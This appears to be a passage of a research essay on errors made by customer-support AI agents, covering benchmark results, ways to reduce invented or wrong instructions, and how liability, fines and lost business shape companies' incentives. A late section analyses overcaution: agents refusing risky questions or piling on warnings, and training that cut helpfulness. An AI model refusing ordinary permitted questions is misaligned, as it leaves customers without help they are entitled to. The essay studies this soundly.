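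A manual helps, but the model can still pick the wrong part of it. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, mostly older or smaller ones, a manufacturer's troubleshooting flowcharts for industrial equipment. When a user reported something the flowchart did not cover, the models invented a step in 2% to 9% of cases and recommended a real step that did not apply in 16% to 67%. Software that only checks whether each step appears in the manual would not catch the second kind of error.

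Two other tests suggest that diagnosing faults and handling voice calls are even harder. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), the best model found the fault in a simulated appliance 61% of the time. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), voice agents completed 29% of simulated calls to a utility company.

These figures don't show how often a human employee would have been wrong. Stoianov and colleagues could fully verify only 75% of the factual claims in human operators' replies against the documents and records available to the AI agent. Many of the other claims were probably correct, because the operators could see customer records that the agent could not.

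### Which measures reduce errors, and at what cost?

Finding out which product the customer owns is probably the cheapest way to improve accuracy. Rossi and colleagues tested their system for ship manuals with 100 questions, varying whether a question used the manual's terms and whether it named the right document. About 36% of answers were wrong when the question lacked one of these, and over half were wrong when it lacked both. Practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) also found it hard to make software distinguish similar product pages.

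A deployer can ask for the model number on the label and search only that machine's manual. LinkedIn does something similar. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company tags each help document by product, language and date so that the agent can search only current documents about the right product.

An agent can still make mistakes after finding the right page. When Stoianov and colleagues gave their agent the correct passages, the share of its answers with unsupported claims or similar faults fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. In the banking simulation, the best model completed only 39.7% of tasks even when given all the right documents. The safest way to use a correct passage is probably to show customers the manual's own steps, word for word. This prevents invented and missing steps as long as the software retrieves the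 whole procedure, but it doesn't help customers who find the manual confusing.

LinkedIn's engineers took a milder approach and made the agent base its answers on the retrieved articles instead of the model's general knowledge. In a simulation with 100 past support conversations, the rate of unsupported claims fell from about 5% to under 0.1%, and the share of complete answers rose from about 79% to 88%. The improvement is probably real, but the exact error rate is doubtful because it was estimated by an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers only 87% of the time, which is not accurate enough to measure one error in a thousand.

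Checking the draft answer can catch some of the remaining errors. Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 criticise and revise its own drafts, which reduced the share of faulty answers from 17.5% to 15.8%. But the share of replies that met the customer's need also fell, from 86% to 83%.

More specific checks worked better. Assessors read 674 of the T-Tech agent's answers, and the researchers turned recurring mistakes, such as leaving out when a bonus would arrive, into yes-or-no checks. They then trained the agent with ten of these checks, penalizing it for any it failed and for not addressing the customer's need. Faulty answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share of replies that met the customer's need rose by ten percentage points. An espresso company could similarly check whether a descaling answer mentions the boiler pressure.

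Training can also teach a model to reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on 100 questions about a Samsung television, half of them from customer forums. The manual did not cover many of the forum questions. Reviewers found invented information in 13 of the original model's answers and in 6 after the best training. Most of that drop came from better training examples in general. Adding examples in which the right reply was "I don't know" reduced the answers with invented information only from 7 to 6 but raised the number of good replies from 82 to 91.

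Some questions should go to a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that over 90% of the handovers made by an agent for sorting customers' problems were appropriate (precision), and that the agent caught over 90% of the cases that needed one (recall). Missing even a few percent of cases would be too many if the question is how to open a boiler. For the few jobs a company knows to be dangerous, a fixed rule that sends the question to a person seems safer than letting the model decide.

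A person can also approve the instructions in advance. *AssemblyLens* (2026) describes software that turns furniture manuals into instructions for blind people. In the final writing stage, it got 31 of 34 manuals right, and human reviewers corrected the other three. One error was an invented ban on power drills. An espresso manufacturer could have an employee approve one descaling answer for each machine and let the agent reuse it. A large retailer could do this only for its most dangerous products.

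Auditing the logs can reveal errors that testing missed. LinkedIn's engineers usually run their improvement cycle every week and can restore an earlier version if a change makes the agent worse. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that similar systematic evaluation raised customer satisfaction with five agents.

These studies report little about what the measures cost. The more accurate T-Tech agent reduced some costs, because it closed 81% of conversations without a human operator, up from 63%, and cut operator time per customer by 30%. Improving accuracy will not always reduce costs. Approving answers by hand takes staff time, and preventing a rare omission in a descaling answer may not reduce the number of calls the company receives.

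### The Hand formula and the customers who never claim

An American judge once reduced the question of what counts as reasonable care to a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner should have taken a precaution if its burden, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

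B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose an espresso machine company's support agent omits a pressure step from its descaling instructions, and this injures 50 people a year, each of whom loses 6,000. A fixed warning above every descaling answer might cost 1,000 a year and prevent half of those injuries, or 150,000 of harm, so the company should add it. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but American courts often weigh the same three factors: the cost of the precaution, the likelihood of injury and its severity.

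Under the formula, a company need only reduce errors while each reduction prevents more harm than it costs. If a company's errors cause an expected 500,000 of harm a year and it can halve them for 100,000, it should, because this prevents 250,000 of harm. Halving them again for another 100,000 prevents 125,000 and is still worthwhile. A third halving at the same price would prevent only 62,500, so the company could reasonably stop after two.

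A court applies the formula only if someone sues. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability deters too little when companies can expect to escape lawsuits. This can happen because each victim's loss is too small to be worth a claim, or because victims cannot tell who caused it. Both problems are common when support agents give wrong answers. A customer who ruins a $300 appliance may blame themselves, and may have closed the chat without saving it.

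People fail to claim even for serious injuries. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records in New York State with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. The claim rate for injuries caused by support agents' instructions could be much higher, because patients often can't tell a medical mistake from the course of their illness, whereas someone scalded by a coffee machine at least knows what burned them.

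### An invented company with a million conversations

In this invented example, a company's support agent has a million conversations a year, and 2% of them, or 20,000, contain a wrong answer. (That rate lies between T-Tech's rate for critical errors and its rate for errors of any kind.) One in 20 of the wrong answers costs the customer 300 dollars, so 1,000 customers lose a total of 300,000 dollars. If only 3% of them claim, and the company pays every claim in full, it pays 9,000 dollars.

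The agent also causes one serious injury every five years, with a loss of a million dollars, or an average of 200,000 dollars a year. Badly injured people are much more likely to find a lawyer, so suppose they claim 80% of the time. The expected liability is then 160,000 dollars a year.

| | Harm per year | Share claimed | Liability per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small losses | $300,000 | 3% | $9,000 |
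| Serious injuries | $200,000 | 80% | $160,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | | $169,000 |
| Effect of halving all errors | $250,000 prevented | | $84,500 saved |

The company could halve these errors for 100,000 dollars a year. This would prevent 250,000 dollars of harm, so it is worth doing under the Hand formula. But it would reduce the company's liability by only 84,500 dollars, so a company that looked only at its own costs would not spend the money.

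On these figures, liability gives companies a good reason to prevent scalds but almost no reason to prevent ruined appliances. Small losses make up 60% of the harm but only about 5% of the liability. Halving only these losses would prevent 150,000 dollars of harm but save the company just 4,500 dollars. Halving only the serious injuries would save it 80,000 dollars, so it would pay 30,000 dollars for boiler warnings that did this, even with no change in the law.

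Even the incentive to prevent injuries may be weaker in practice, because the accidents are rare. In most years the company pays about 9,000 dollars and the agent looks safe. A manager with an annual budget could easily cut the testing and never see the consequences.

### How other rules would change the company's choice

The example assumes strict liability, meaning that the company pays every claim whether or not it was careless. A negligence rule could give this company a stronger incentive to buy the measure, because a company that has taken due care pays nothing, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the errors that remain. If courts always recognised the measure as due care and always noticed its absence, the company would avoid all 169,000 dollars of liability by spending 100,000.

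Courts won't be that reliable, because carelessness is hard to prove from outside the company. If half of the claims failed for this reason, the company would expect to pay only 84,500 dollars without the measure and would again not buy it. It would buy the measure only if at least 59% of the claims succeeded (100,000 ÷ 169,000). Strict liability removes this problem, and more people may bring claims because doing so is easier. The EU's new product rules would help less with the small losses, because they don't cover many of them.

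Group actions deal with under-claiming directly. If one action recovered half of the small losses, the company's liability would rise to 310,000 dollars, and halving its errors would save 155,000. The measure pays for itself once customers recover about 13% of their small losses. Group actions suit cases where an agent gave thousands of owners the same wrong step. They are harder to bring when each customer received a different answer, because each may have to show what they read and did. American companies can use their terms to block group actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a term that required customers to bring their claims individually in arbitration.

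A regulator can fine a company even if no customer makes a claim. In this example, fines averaging 31,000 dollars a year would be just enough to justify investing in accuracy, provided that halving the errors also halved the fines. That is about 13 fines a year at Utah's maximum of 2,500 dollars per violation. A regulator could also fine companies for failing to test their agents on dangerous questions, even if no one had been hurt.

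The remaining option is to increase what each successful claimant receives. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) proposes setting the award at the harm divided by the chance that the company will have to pay for it. A 300-dollar loss with a 3% chance of a claim would then bring an award of 10,000 dollars, and the company's total liability would equal the full 500,000 dollars of harm. Courts would probably resist this. The U.S. Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, although it allows more room when the compensation is small. Tripling the small awards, as some state consumer laws allow, would raise the company's liability to only 187,000 dollars, which is not quite enough.

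| Rule in the invented example | Yearly cost without the measure | Yearly cost with it, including its price | Does the company buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, claims as above | $169,000 | $184,500 | No |
| Negligence, courts always judge care correctly | $169,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, half of claims fail for lack of proof | $84,500 | $100,000 | No |
| Strict liability plus a group action for half of the small losses | $310,000 | $255,000 | Yes |
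| Strict liability plus fines averaging $50,000 | $219,000 | $209,500 | Yes |
| Strict liability with triple damages for small losses | $187,000 | $193,500 | No |
| Damages raised to match the full harm | $500,000 | $350,000 | Yes |

These results depend heavily on the price of the measure. At 80,000 dollars, the company would buy it even under the first rule. Insurance at a flat premium would weaken the incentive under every rule, since the insurer would pay the claims whether or not the company bought the measure.

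### What companies have done after an error

The companies in the known disputes usually corrected the particular mistake. Bunnings and Aesthetify, for example, both made sensible changes to their agents' safeguards, but only after a complaint.

Other companies withdrew their AI agents or labelled them. Belanger found no chatbot on Air Canada's website in the days after the ruling, which suggests the airline had removed it. The delivery company DPD disabled the AI in its online chat in January 2024 after it swore at a customer. Cursor responded to its dispute by announcing it would label AI-written emails. Labelling costs little and lets customers know when an AI is answering, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

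Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) gives a much larger figure for withdrawals, from a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers. A company may take a chatbot offline briefly to repair it, so readers can infer little from the headline about how many companies gave up on AI or whether they feared liability.

A few companies have brought back human staff. The head of a security company told Goldman that the payments company Klarna had planned to replace all its human support staff but reversed the plan after complaints about its chatbot's invented answers. Klarna's chief executive has since said publicly that cutting costs lowered the quality of its service, and neither executive gave lawsuits as a reason.

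Publicity and lost customers seem to have mattered more than court awards. BMW Toronto honoured its chatbot's offer after a journalist called, and Cursor apologised as users cancelled. A small award can deter other companies if enough of them hear about it. Air Canada had to pay only about 812 Canadian dollars, but in July 2026 PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) was still using the case to warn businesses about their chatbots.

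Lost business could also change the choice in the invented example. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner (2026), only 27% were willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The 100,000-dollar measure would prevent 500 small losses a year but falls 15,500 dollars short of being worthwhile for the company. If the company would otherwise lose more than 31 dollars in future profit from each affected customer, it should buy the measure without further legal pressure. Lost business has this effect only if customers realise that the agent was wrong, because someone who thinks the appliance was just old may buy the next one from the same shop.

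### Would more liability make support agents less useful?

A company pays for its agent's harmful answers but receives only part of the benefit of its helpful ones. If liability rises, the company's cheapest option may be to have the agent refuse risky questions and refer customers to the manual. Some customers would then guess, or ask a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't have the manual. The low safety scores for phone repair suggest that this could be worse than asking the company's imperfect agent.

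Research on doctors gives some reason to think that liability can encourage wasteful precautions. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied older Americans with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had led doctors to order care with little benefit. The equivalent for a support agent would be adding a long list of warnings to every answer, which customers would soon stop reading.

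The T-Tech experiments produced a similar effect in software. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for avoiding unsupported claims, it made them in 25% of answers, compared with 32% when the reward also counted useful content. But it met the customer's need in 62% of cases instead of 68%. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle customer records, the model that best obeyed prohibitions ranked 14th overall among 16 runs, though this does not show that obeying them caused the low ranking.

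However, accuracy and usefulness can improve together. The deployed version of the T-Tech agent had the lowest rate of faulty answers in the main comparison and answered the most questions. During the live test, the share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34% to 29%. Companies also have a strong commercial reason not to make their agents evasive, because every refused question may become a call to an employee.

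The Hand formula can count the useful answers that customers no longer receive as part of a precaution's cost. Suppose the 100,000-dollar measure also made the invented company's agent refuse 50,000 questions a year that it would have answered correctly. If each refusal cost the customer two dollars' worth of time, the full cost would be 200,000 dollars, still less than the 250,000 dollars of harm prevented. At more than three dollars per refusal, the measure would cost more than the harm it prevented, and a court should not call the company careless for rejecting it.

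Companies can rely less on this argument under strict liability, because they pay for harmful errors even when preventing them would have left customers worse off. The objection is therefore strongest against strict liability with high damages, particularly for a retailer whose agent covers thousands of products. Such a company might reasonably remove repair advice altogether. The objection is much weaker for the espresso machine, because the company can keep answering the descaling question and show the manual's pressure warning with every answer. Refusing is also sometimes right, as it was for the Queensland customer who wanted to rewire an extension cord.

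### Has anyone measured liability's effect on accuracy?

No known study measures whether liability makes chatbots more accurate. Research on support agents compares models, training methods and search systems, but does not compare companies that face different legal rules. The evidence on how companies respond to errors is anecdotal, and most of it mixes the effect of legal risk with that of bad publicity.

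Evidence from other products is not very encouraging. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed the few statistical studies of accident rates for products such as small aircraft and cars, and found no clear sign that product liability had made them safer. They argue that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give companies much of their incentive to make widely sold products safe. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence is too thin to justify this scepticism, and that the law also exists to compensate injured people. Polinsky and Shavell's argument may also be weaker for a small retailer's support agent, which may face less scrutiny from regulators and journalists than a car does.

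Researchers may be able to test this with the EU's new product liability rules, because some countries are adopting them later than others. They could ask support agents in early-adopting and late-adopting countries the same questions, choosing ones where a wrong answer would be dangerous, before and after each law takes effect. The comparison would fail where a company runs one agent for all of Europe, and companies might improve their agents everywhere in anticipation of the stricter rules.
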